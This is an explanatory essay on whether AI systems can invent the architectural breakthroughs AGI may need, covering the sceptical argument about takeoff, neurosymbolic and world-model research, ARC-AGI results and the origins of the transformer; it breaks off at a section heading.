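# Can AI systems invent the architectures needed for AGI?

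## What is the argument that AI cannot invent its own successor?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Researchers disagree about whether today's kind of system will reach AGI with more computing power and steady refinement, or whether a new idea is needed first. They also disagree about whether an AI could come up with that idea. The answers affect how fast AI might improve once companies hand most of their research over to AI systems.

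On 14 February 2026, at Stanford's student hackathon, TreeHacks, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman bet that "there is another new architecture to find", as big an advance as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He added that AI models had become good enough to help look for it. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the remark as a retreat. Marcus had argued in 2022 that making language models bigger would not produce AGI and that the field needed new architectures. By Marcus's account, Altman ridiculed that argument at the time and later claimed to know how to build AGI.

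Altman claimed less than Marcus's headline does. He bet that a better architecture exists, which is compatible with AGI arriving before anyone finds it. The Stanford Daily reported in *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) that he told the same audience that current sophomores would graduate into a world with AGI, in about 2028. Marcus takes the bet as an admission that something essential is missing, but Altman seems to have meant a further improvement that AI itself would help to find.

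### Architectures, training and loss

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. Large models have billions of them. A network's architecture is the design of what its parts compute and how they connect. It doesn't include the training data, the size of the network or the final values of the weights, so two companies can use the same architecture and end up with very different models.

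Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and runs these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer first performs an operation called attention. For every token, it computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" for each token up to that point, giving better matches higher scores. The softmax function turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and the layer mixes in information from the other tokens in those proportions. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", attention can carry information from "trophy" to "it". A small ordinary network then processes each token separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure. At the end, the model gives a probability for every token that might come next.

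A model's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The model predicts the next token in real text, and an algorithm nudges each weight in the direction that would have made the right token more probable, over trillions of tokens. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) shows how to score the result with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The score is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.05 gives 3.0. The average score over all tokens in a test text is the pretraining loss, and lower is better.

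Pretraining is only the first stage. In the second, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good results, and this is where it learns to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. It is also hard to tell from the loss alone why it is falling. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years, but bigger computers, better data and new ideas can all lower it.

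### Four sizes of change

Whether AI can produce "new ideas" depends a good deal on how big the ideas have to be. Changes to AI systems come in roughly four sizes.

The smallest change is to tune a setting, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, or the number of attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation within a layer. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, which describes models whose weights the company released, lists 64 query heads per layer. Trying 48 instead changes a number but keeps all the same parts.

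A new component changes what one part of the model computes, and the same OpenAI models contain an example. In ordinary attention, a head's shares must add up to one, so it has to spread its full attention over the text even when nothing in it is relevant. If sⱼ is the score of token j, its share is exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ). OpenAI's version adds exp(b) to the denominator, where b is a learned number, so the share becomes exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(sₖ)). When b is large compared with the scores, all the shares shrink towards zero and the head can attend to almost nothing. Somebody had to notice the problem and find a fix, but the result is still a transformer and trains in the same way.

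Small changes like these do add up. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public model recipe and a public body of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two. Six years of better recipes cut the computing power needed for a given benchmark performance by a factor of 3.7, and better data cut it by a factor of 12. The models were tiny by current standards and the benchmarks fairly easy, so the exact figures may not apply to the largest systems. The transformer was also already standard in 2019, so the factor of 3.7 reflects refinements and doesn't show how much replacing the whole architecture would help.

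The move from recurrent networks to transformers did replace it. A recurrent network, such as the long short-term memory (LSTM) network that Altman had in mind, reads text one token at a time and computes a new summary from the previous summary and the current token: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). Anything the network needs from the start of a long passage has to be carried through every step in between, and step 500 cannot begin before step 499 has finished. In a transformer, every token can draw directly on every earlier one, and training can work on all positions in a passage at once, which suits modern chips. Researchers still trained the network by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, often on the same tasks as before.

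The largest change is a new paradigm, meaning a new framework for designing systems and judging progress. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, displaced hand-written rules in this way. Under the old framework, linguists built a translation program by writing dictionary entries and grammar rules, and improved it by writing more. Under deep learning, engineers choose an architecture, a body of data and a loss function, and training produces a network that can translate but whose method people cannot easily read. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the many techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large body of text.

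The line between an architecture and a paradigm is blurry, and people use "paradigm" loosely. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies the word to both the transformer and deep learning. It distinguishes two well-known sceptics by how large a change they expect: the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may be a deep learning system other than a language model, while Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else. Altman's comparison with the LSTM concerns an architecture, so even if he had said that AGI requires such an advance, he would not have conceded that it requires a new paradigm.

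### Automated research and takeoff

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, separates the tasks of research engineers, such as writing code, fixing bugs and keeping experiments running, from those of research scientists, who come up with hypotheses, interpret surprises and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Engineering work has been automated the most. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. But the share of code a model writes is poor evidence about who had the ideas. As of January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for proposing research ideas or setting a research direction.

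People hope or fear that the process will feed on itself. The mathematician I. J. Good reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." This process is now called recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it as a cycle in which each round of improvements must increase the capacity for further improvement. It need not involve a program rewriting its own code. By that definition, the fact that AI does a growing share of research does not establish that recursive self-improvement is under way.

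Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A slow takeoff might last decades, and a fast one months or less. Many people in the field expect AI that improves AI to cause a fast takeoff, but Naam (2026) disputes this in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

### The argument in four steps

The sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. AGI needs a paradigm-level breakthrough, an idea that changes what kind of system people build or how it learns.
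2. Current AI systems cannot reliably produce such a breakthrough.
3. So humans must produce it, at human speed.
4. So automating the rest of AI research will not by itself accelerate takeoff.

Somebody can reject any one of these and keep the others. Someone who denies that AGI needs a breakthrough thinks language models will keep improving, with more computing power and many smaller changes, until they can do everything people can. In that case, whether AI is capable of deep invention hardly matters for getting to AGI. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, guesses that more than 95% of people who work on AI safety hold a similar view, that language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at essentially everything. Byrnes disagrees and thinks language models will never get there.

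The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that AI systems get better at objectives that people give them, and that there was no such objective for discovering calculus or quantum mechanics. For the foreseeable future, he expects humans to make the advances in AI that require new ideas or fundamental changes in design. He leaves it to those who predict an intelligence explosion to show how optimization could produce new concepts. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) attributes the limits of current AI to its failure to construct explicit models of how things work and check them independently. By the paper's own account, a system that kept making verified discoveries across changing fields without any equivalent of these models and checks would count strongly against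 this view.

Anyone who rejects this second step must believe that current systems can find a paradigm-level idea, whether by searching through many candidates or by something more like reasoning. The word "reliably" makes the dispute hard to settle, because one machine-made breakthrough could be luck, and the absence of any so far is weak evidence when human researchers have produced very few.

Even if AI cannot have the decisive idea alone, it does not necessarily follow that the search must proceed at "human speed". AI can still write the code, run the trials and weed out failures for the people who might have the idea, which is roughly what Altman proposed. A critic of the third step therefore needs to show only that such help shortens the search considerably. Byrnes doubts that AI's help will be anything special, and puts language models in the same category as PyTorch, a standard software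 library for building neural networks. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) suggests that adding more AI agents would not produce insights sooner, because insights come one after another. It allows that a system thinking 100 times faster than a person could fit a year of such work into a few days, but this would help only if AI can have the insights in the first place.

Humans may also invent the next paradigm soon enough to matter, even without AI doing it for them. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than another t years is T / (T + t). Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the chance of an equally large advance is one quarter within three years and one half within nine. Counting instead from modern deep learning,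 which the essay dates to 2010, it is one quarter within about five years and one half within sixteen. The rule contains no information about AI, and the essay assumes that one advance of this size would be enough for AGI. Still, the estimate is enough to refute the common inference that AGI must be far away if it needs a new paradigm.

Toner and colleagues describe the view behind the conclusion about takeoff as an "Amdahl's law" model, after a principle in computing. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, making the other nine tenths instantaneous speeds up the whole at most tenfold. Someone who holds this view can accept every report of AI taking over coding and experiments without changing their mind, because those reports concern the part of the work that speeds up. Toner and colleagues found that the opposing camp is just as hard to persuade with evidence, since its members expect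 today's bottlenecks to be overcome in turn.

But one can accept every step before the conclusion and still expect a fast takeoff, as Byrnes does. He thinks humans will find the next paradigm, and he guesses that zero to 30 person-years of further research will separate its first impressive results from superintelligence, with no need for recursive self-improvement. Takeoff begins at roughly human level, so if AGI has to wait for a breakthrough, takeoff does too. After the breakthrough, the AI systems doing research would be of the new kind, and the limits of current systems need not apply to them. The first three steps therefore give a reason to expect takeoff to start later. To show that it would also be slow, a sceptic needs a further premise, such as that the new systems would take years to scale up, or that going far beyond human level would require more breakthroughs that these systems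 could not make quickly either.

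## Which ideas are said to be missing, and does AGI need them?

Marcus and LeCun both think today's language models will not become AGI, but they have argued for years about what to add. Marcus wants neurosymbolic integration, which joins neural networks to explicit symbols and rules. LeCun wants networks with a better world model, an internal representation of how an environment works that lets a system predict the effects of its actions. Other researchers, including some who helped build today's models, think the main gap is that a model stops learning once its developer releases it. The first step of the sceptical argument holds only if AGI needs at least one such idea that nobody has had yet.

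### A network that could not copy odd numbers

Symbolic AI, the older of the two traditions that Marcus wants to join, works with explicit facts and if-then rules. Much of its power comes from variables. In y = x + 2, x can stand for any number. Attaching a particular number to x is called variable binding, and it lets a program do the addition the same way whether or not it has processed that number before. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus argues that robust AI needs this machinery. He usually illustrates what goes wrong without it by describing an experiment he first ran in 1998.

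He trained a small network to copy binary numbers, so that an input of 1010 should produce 1010. All the training numbers were even, so they all ended in 0. The network correctly copied even numbers it had not seen in training, but when he gave it 1111, it typically produced 1110. People who see the same few examples assume that the rule is to copy everything, including the last digit.

The network failed because of how training updates its weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weight from input i to unit j by −η · δⱼ · xᵢ, where η is the learning rate, δⱼ measures unit j's contribution to the error, and xᵢ is the value of the input. The last input was 0 in every training example, so the weights leading out of it kept their starting values. The correct last output was always 0, so training pushed that output towards 0 whatever the input. And because each output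 unit has its own weights, learning to copy the first three digits didn't help the network copy the fourth. The network had learned to copy each of the first three digits separately and to output 0 for the last, whereas a person would have learned one operation on a variable. Marcus found that adding hidden layers made no difference.

This particular failure is easy to fix. Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, ran the task with five-digit numbers. On the odd numbers, a plain one-layer network had an average squared error of 0.99, and a convolutional network had an error of 0.00003. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so anything it learns about the first digit also applies to the last. Three other designs also worked, though the researchers called one a "cheap hack". They had picked each design to suit the problem. They also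 point out that the even numbers alone do not determine what should happen to a last digit of 1. Something besides those numbers has to lead the network to treat all the digits alike, and the dispute is about whether engineers must build that in or training on enough varied data can produce it.

### Why discrete symbols are hard to train

Training a network together with symbolic machinery inside it is hard because gradient descent needs the error to change smoothly as the weights change. Suppose a network classifies two handwritten digits and passes the results to an ordinary addition routine. If it assigns the first digit a 60% probability of being a 7 and a 40% probability of being a 1, the routine receives a 7. Adjusting a weight so that the split becomes 61% to 39% doesn't change the 7, the sum or the error. The gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent can't determine which way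 to move the weight.

The network can pass on probabilities instead of decisions. If p₁(a) is the probability that the first image shows the digit a, and p₂(b) is the probability that the second shows b, then

P(sum = s) = Σₐ p₁(a) · p₂(s − a)

Every small change in the probabilities now changes the result a little, so the network can learn to read digits from examples that give only the correct sum. But the calculation can become enormous: two images have 100 possible joint readings, and ten images have ten billion. Some methods make it easier by exploiting the structure of particular problems. However, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that the general form of this calculation is #P-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always works.

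They consider giving the symbols a shared meaning just as big a challenge. If a network is trained only to make the digits it reads in two images add up to the digit it reads in a third, it can always succeed by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. In another of their examples, a driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians learns to represent pedestrians as red lights. It stops correctly until someone reuses it in an ambulance, which is allowed to cross red lights and could therefore fail to stop for pedestrians.

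Marra and colleagues also point out that the symbolic part doesn't have to be smooth, contrary to a common belief. One technique treats a solver as a black box, runs it again on slightly altered inputs, and uses the difference between the answers in place of the slope. So symbols make training awkward and computationally demanding, but not impossible. LeCun's claim that neurosymbolic approaches are "incompatible" with neural-network learning, reported in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, therefore seems too strong.

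### AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and other hybrids

The simplest hybrid is a network that calls a symbolic program, much as a person uses a calculator. In the Program-Aided Language model, a language model translates a question into Python code, the computer runs it, and the language model puts the result back into words. Training does not have to pass through the program, because the model and the program exchange only text.

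Engineers can also build rules into the network. A logic tensor network gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Given the rule that all cats are mammals, training might add a penalty of 0.6 whenever the network rates an animal 0.9 for "cat" and 0.3 for "mammal". These penalties shape the weights, but Marra and colleagues stress that they do not guarantee the network will follow the rule on a new input.

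Some of the best-known results have come from networks that guide a symbolic search. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in plane geometry. Its symbolic engine starts from the premises of a problem and applies fixed rules until it reaches the conclusion or runs out of new statements. For example, given a triangle ABC with AB = AC, the engine runs out of new statements before it can prove that the angles at B and C are equal. A language model then adds a new point, D, the midpoint of BC. The engine restarts with the added facts that BD = DC and that D lies on BC, and finishes the proof.

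The engine cannot invent such points, and there are infinitely many possibilities. To teach a language model to suggest good ones, the researchers generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, let the engine deduce what it could, and traced each conclusion back to the premises it depended on. Some of the proofs relied on points that were not needed to state the theorem. The researchers moved these points from the premises into the proof, as steps for the language model to learn. The engine alone solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems, and with the trained language model it solved 25. When rules of thumb written by people replaced the trained model, the engine solved 18, and with suggestions from GPT-4, a general language model of the time, it solved 15.

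AlphaProof applies the same division of labour to more of mathematics. It works in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A transformer with three billion weights suggests next steps and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be, and a search tries the most promising branches. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaProof trained on about 80 million problems translated into Lean by another language model. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) adds that people first translated the contest problems into formal language by hand, and that some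 solutions took up to three days.

### The part nobody has invented

In both systems, humans supplied the symbols. Mathematicians had already defined points, lines and valid steps, and programmers had written the definitions down. Everyday life has no equivalent of Lean. Cyc, begun in 1984 as an attempt to write one, now holds more than 25 million statements such as "a daughter is a child", but many common-sense rules have exceptions. In the Scientific American article, which first appeared in Nature, the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling says that turning common sense into mathematics this way "is almost surely a bad idea".

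A general hybrid would need to work out for itself which objects, categories and rules suit a new situation, and when to reason with them. The computer scientist Brandon Colelough describes the missing part as a "conductor" that decides when each kind of processing should take over, and thinks AlphaGeometry has one for its narrow field. If someone built one that worked in any domain, he says, "that would be AGI for me". *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a well-known classification that runs from ordinary neural networks to complete fusion of the neural and the symbolic. The classification's creator said that no existing system had reached complete fusion.

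In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reports a Tufts University experiment on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving stacked pieces one at a time. A robot with a neural network for vision and a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks, against 34% for the best purely neural system. With four blocks, which neither had practised, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural systems failed completely. But the researchers had built the hybrid for this purpose, and Marcus says he wants a general system that can work out what each occasion requires. So neurosymbolic systems work in many narrow cases, but their advocates are still waiting for the general version that AGI would supposedly need.

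### Predicting the world without predicting every pixel

Generative world models extend the language model's approach to video: they learn to predict the coming frames in full. LeCun objects that most of what they have to predict is irrelevant. A model of a street has to draw every moving leaf, while a driver needs to know only where the cars and pedestrians will be. In a position paper of 2022, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed to predict an abstract description of the future instead. He calls the design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, and in a simple form it minimises

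L = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

Here x is what the system has seen so far, a is an action, and y is what it sees next. The encoder E turns x and y into lists of numbers called embeddings. The predictor P uses the embedding of x and the action to estimate the embedding of y, and L is the squared distance between the estimate and the actual embedding of y. The system doesn't have to redraw the scene, so the encoder can leave out the leaves.

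The encoder E can also discard all information about the input by giving the same list of numbers for every input. The predictor is then always right and the loss is zero, but the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this representational collapse. It cannot happen in the same way when a model predicts pixels, because the target is the recorded image, which the model cannot change.

One remedy computes E(y) with a slowly updated copy of the encoder and blocks gradients through that copy, so that training cannot directly shift the target to make the task easier. Another penalizes embeddings whose numbers vary too little from one input to the next or duplicate each other. In late 2025 Randall Balestriero and LeCun proposed a simpler version, LeJEPA, which discourages constant outputs by pushing the embeddings as a whole towards a bell-shaped distribution that spreads equally in all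 directions.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, is the best-known test of the idea on robots. Researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms. To plan, it predicts the results of many candidate actions and picks the one that should bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. In labs that weren't in its training data, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in most attempts. It took 16 seconds to plan each action, while a generative video model from Nvidia took about four minutes and did worse. LeWorldModel, a small JEPA from 2026, trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours and plans up to 48 times faster than systems built on large pretrained models.

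Generative models have advanced as well. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (August 2025) turns a written description into a scene that a user can explore at 24 frames per second and that stays consistent for a few minutes. The company's Dreamer 4 (September 2025) learned a model of Minecraft from recorded play and trained an agent entirely inside that model. The agent found diamonds in the real game, which takes more than 20,000 actions, but in fewer than 1% of attempts.

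JEPA thus looks better for fast robot planning, and generative models look better for making worlds in which to train other agents. Neither result comes close to showing that AGI requires either approach. LeCun has already had the idea for JEPA, which also matters for the sceptical argument. If AGI needs JEPA, most of the remaining work is to enlarge and refine a known design, rather than to find a breakthrough that nobody can yet describe.

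### Who thinks that current methods fall short

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match human intelligence. Scientific American reports that the vast majority said no. They answered before most of the past year's results, but many prominent researchers have given similar answers for different reasons.

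Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call hybrids the most promising path to AI that combines pattern recognition with robust reasoning. But Marcus told Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that neuro-symbolic integration alone would not produce a system that can watch something and build a structured account of how it works. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks this direction is probably a mistake. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that methods that rely on human knowledge repeatedly lose to general methods that use more computing power.

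LeCun, who left Meta to found a company around world models, shares Sutton's dislike of hand-built knowledge. According to Marcus's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, LeCun has come to accept that human-like AI must manipulate symbols but expects it to learn how.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. He was most troubled that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but has less feel for the subject than a gifted student who has practised for 100. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, is less sure that anything is missing. In December 2025 he said that scaling would at least be a key part of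 AGI and might be all of it, though he guessed that one or two more big breakthroughs would be needed.

At OpenAI, Tworek believed that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece, and in 2024 he expected AGI in 2025. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with him and Rohan Anil, explains why he changed his mind. Laboratories design training tasks for the skills they want and then test the model on similar tasks, so scores rise. But users bring vaguer problems, in combinations that nobody prepared for. When the model fails, people have to collect the failures and train it again, so most of the learning happens in the laboratory.

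A released model can take in new information through its prompt, but the prompt has limited room and the model loses what it learned there when the conversation ends. Developers can instead keep adjusting the weights, but this takes a lot of data and can erase older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Tworek and Anil founded Core Automation to find an architecture that keeps learning after release without either drawback. Anil, who helped to lead the pretraining of Google's Gemini models, also says that a transformer does only a fixed amount of sequential computation per token, through at most about a hundred layers. He sees the long written reasoning of current models as a workaround, since each extra token gives the model another pass through the layers. Tworek and Anil don't think the new design has to abandon the transformer altogether.

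Sakana AI (2026), a Japanese company, announced in September that it had a group looking for other paradigms. Its technology chief, Llion Jones, co-invented the transformer. The company says that current systems make up facts, do badly in new situations and use a lot of energy, whereas animals learn continuously and from far less data. Its candidates include networks whose artificial neurons carry information in the timing of their activity, and a way of training networks with up to 1,000 layers without backpropagation, the method nearly all networks use to work out how much each connection contributed to an error. Sakana AI argues that it would be surprising if no major breakthroughs were left. That is probably true, but it doesn't imply that AGI needs one, and the company says it would want more efficient systems even if the current paradigm reached AGI.

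These researchers know the technology well, and several have also founded companies that depend on current methods falling short. They disagree about whether the missing piece is explicit symbols, abstract prediction, better generalisation, or learning after release. They could all be partly right, but their agreement that something is missing is weaker evidence for any particular idea than a list of famous names suggests.

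### What networks have learned without being told

Much of the case for built-in symbols rests on claims about what networks cannot learn for themselves, which researchers can now test by looking inside them. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports something very like variables in Meta's language model Llama3-70B. Some of the model's attention heads convert tokens into abstract roles, later heads use the pattern of roles to predict the next one, and a final group retrieves the token that fills that role.

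*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) describes how a transformer developed this ability during training. The researchers trained it on 17-line programs with lines such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, and asked it for the value of a variable like z. At first it guessed digits at random and was right 12% of the time. Then it learned to give a number from the first lines of the program, which was right 56% of the time. Much later it began to follow the chain of assignments, and its accuracy passed 99.9%. When the researchers replaced its internal record of the 8 with that of another digit, the transformer carried the new digit along the chain and gave it as the answer. However, the test programs came from the same generator as the training programs, and no chain was longer than four steps, so the result doesn't show the kind of extrapolation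 that Marcus's network failed at.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) comes closer. Li and Webb trained networks to complete patterns of the form ABA or ABB with arbitrary tokens. Marcus used such patterns in 1999 to show that seven-month-old infants can extract an abstract rule from syllables like "la ta ta". To test whether a network represented the roles A and B separately from the tokens, Li and Webb swapped its internal activity for the two roles and counted how often its answer changed to the one the other rule would give. With 200 training examples the answer almost never changed, and with 100,000 it always did. A bigger vocabulary also made the change more frequent. Multilayer perceptrons, the type of network that could not copy odd numbers, developed the same mechanism.

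Li and Webb also trained networks on tokens that only appeared in one role, then tested them with the roles reversed. This is much like training a network on numbers that always end in 0 and then testing it on numbers that end in 1. The networks failed with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, but both transformers and perceptrons passed with larger vocabularies. So a network can learn to bind variables from sufficiently diverse data, at least in a toy task, although it needs far more examples than an infant does.

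Marcus never said that systems could not learn symbol manipulation. In his reply to LeCun, he divided systems into three groups: those with symbol manipulation built in, those that can learn it, and those that cannot learn it reliably. He put the deep learning systems of the time in the third group. The newer experiments suggest that some networks belong in the second. His remaining objection is that they are unreliable.

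The evidence on world models is also mixed. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they altered that internal board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. But Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported in 2024 that a transformer trained on taxi routes in Manhattan gave almost perfect directions even though its implied map contained streets that do not exist. When they closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. In 2025 Vafa's group found that a model which predicted planetary orbits well had not learned Newton's law of gravity and produced nonsensical forces instead. Good prediction therefore does not guarantee a good world model. But these were small networks trained on one kind of data, so the results are weak evidence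 about what a frontier model can work out.

### The ARC-AGI results

The ARC-AGI series tests how well a system handles problems it hasn't practised. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it. ARC-AGI-3 replaces these puzzles with small games without instructions, so the player has to learn what the controls do and what the goal is by playing. It comes about as close as any benchmark to testing whether a system can build a world model on the spot.

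When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its games, while the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and, as ARC Prize confirmed, 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Astra also scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, where OpenAI's o3 had scored 3% in May 2025.

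The November scores weaken the case, based on the March scores, that this kind of AI cannot handle novelty. Astra's two results differ by nearly 30 points, which shows that the setup around the model matters, and people may have built part of the solution into that setup. The companies also keep their designs largely secret, so some of the gain may come from an important new idea. If so, finding it did not delay progress for long. But each game is short, and a perfect score does not show that a model could learn a job over several months, which is the ability Tworek finds missing.

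Explicit symbolic search does surprisingly well on these puzzles for its cost. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with a neural solver that had won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, where entries must run on limited hardware. So combining the two approaches can help when computing power is scarce, but Astra's far higher score makes it hard to argue that the puzzles require a purpose-built hybrid.

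### Have language models become hybrids?

Marcus answered results like these in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), where he argued that the industry had resisted hybrids for decades and then built them without admitting it. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 could write Python code, run it and use the results, and a Python interpreter is fully symbolic. A model that has trouble moving the disks of the Tower of Hanoi one by one can write a short program that solves the puzzle without error. Marra and colleagues agree that solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers are already central to frontier models, both as tools and as a source of training signals.

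This is a fair point against anyone who said that symbols were useless, but it weakens the first step of the sceptical argument. If a language model with a Python interpreter counts as neurosymbolic integration, then fairly ordinary engineering has already achieved the integration, and AGI does not have to wait for it. If it doesn't count, because real integration requires a general conductor that forms its own symbols, then the success of o3 and Grok 4 is not evidence for it, and the question is what such a conductor would do that current models cannot. A language model already decides when to write code, what the variables in it should stand for and whether to trust the output. It makes mistakes at this, but they have been getting rarer, and the past year's results give no sign that this trend has stopped.

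The strongest case for a missing idea is now Tworek's, which concerns continual learning. The ARC-AGI scores and the studies of variable binding don't show that a model can learn from months of work, as a new employee does, without forgetting what it knew before. But AGI may not need a new architecture for that. A model could keep written notes, search them when necessary and be retrained every few weeks, which would be clumsy but might be enough for most jobs. Nobody has shown whether this will work, so the first step of the argument remains a reasonable guess.

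## How were earlier architectural breakthroughs made, and how much did they matter?

Altman compared the advance he expects to the transformer, so the transformer's history is useful evidence of what such an advance involves. Several members of the Google team that invented it have described how they did so, and later researchers have measured how much computing power it saves. Almost every part of the design already existed when the team began.

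### Where the parts came from

Attention began as a repair to recurrent translation systems. In those systems, one recurrent network read a sentence and compressed it into a single list of numbers, and a second network wrote the translation from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the list was a bottleneck, since a sentence of 50 words had to fit into the same space as a sentence of five. They kept a separate list hⱼ for every source word and gave the second network a fresh weighted average each time it produced a word:

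cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

The weights αᵢⱼ add up to one, and each measures how relevant source word j is to output word i. They vary smoothly, so gradient descent can learn them. On English-to-French translation, the change raised the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones, from 17.8 to 26.8. In an account published by the AI newsletter Turing Post, Bahdanau said he first tried moving two "cursors" through the source and the translation, then remembered how his eyes went back and forth between the texts in translation exercises at school.

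Bahdanau's system still used recurrent networks to read and write. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) did without them on the smaller task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The basic model ignored word order and got 86.3% of the test pairs right with 382,000 weights, the same score as a recurrent model with 3.4 million. Adding self-attention, which lets the words within each sentence attend to one another, raised the score to 86.8%. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the paper's four authors, later proposed the transformer.

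Two other parts make deep networks easier to train. A residual connection adds a layer's input x to its output f(x), so the layer only has to learn a correction to x. Kaiming He and colleagues originally developed it for image recognition. Layer normalisation, which Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2016, rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard range. The original transformer applies both to every attention operation and small network, as LayerNorm(x + f(x)).

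The last borrowed part deals with word order. Attention by itself treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same collection of words, so the network needs information about each word's position. The transformer adds a pattern of numbers to each token, with a different pattern for each position. The team tried fixed patterns made of sine waves and patterns learned during training, and the results were nearly identical. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and Grangier, 2017) had already used learned patterns.

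### Dropping recurrence

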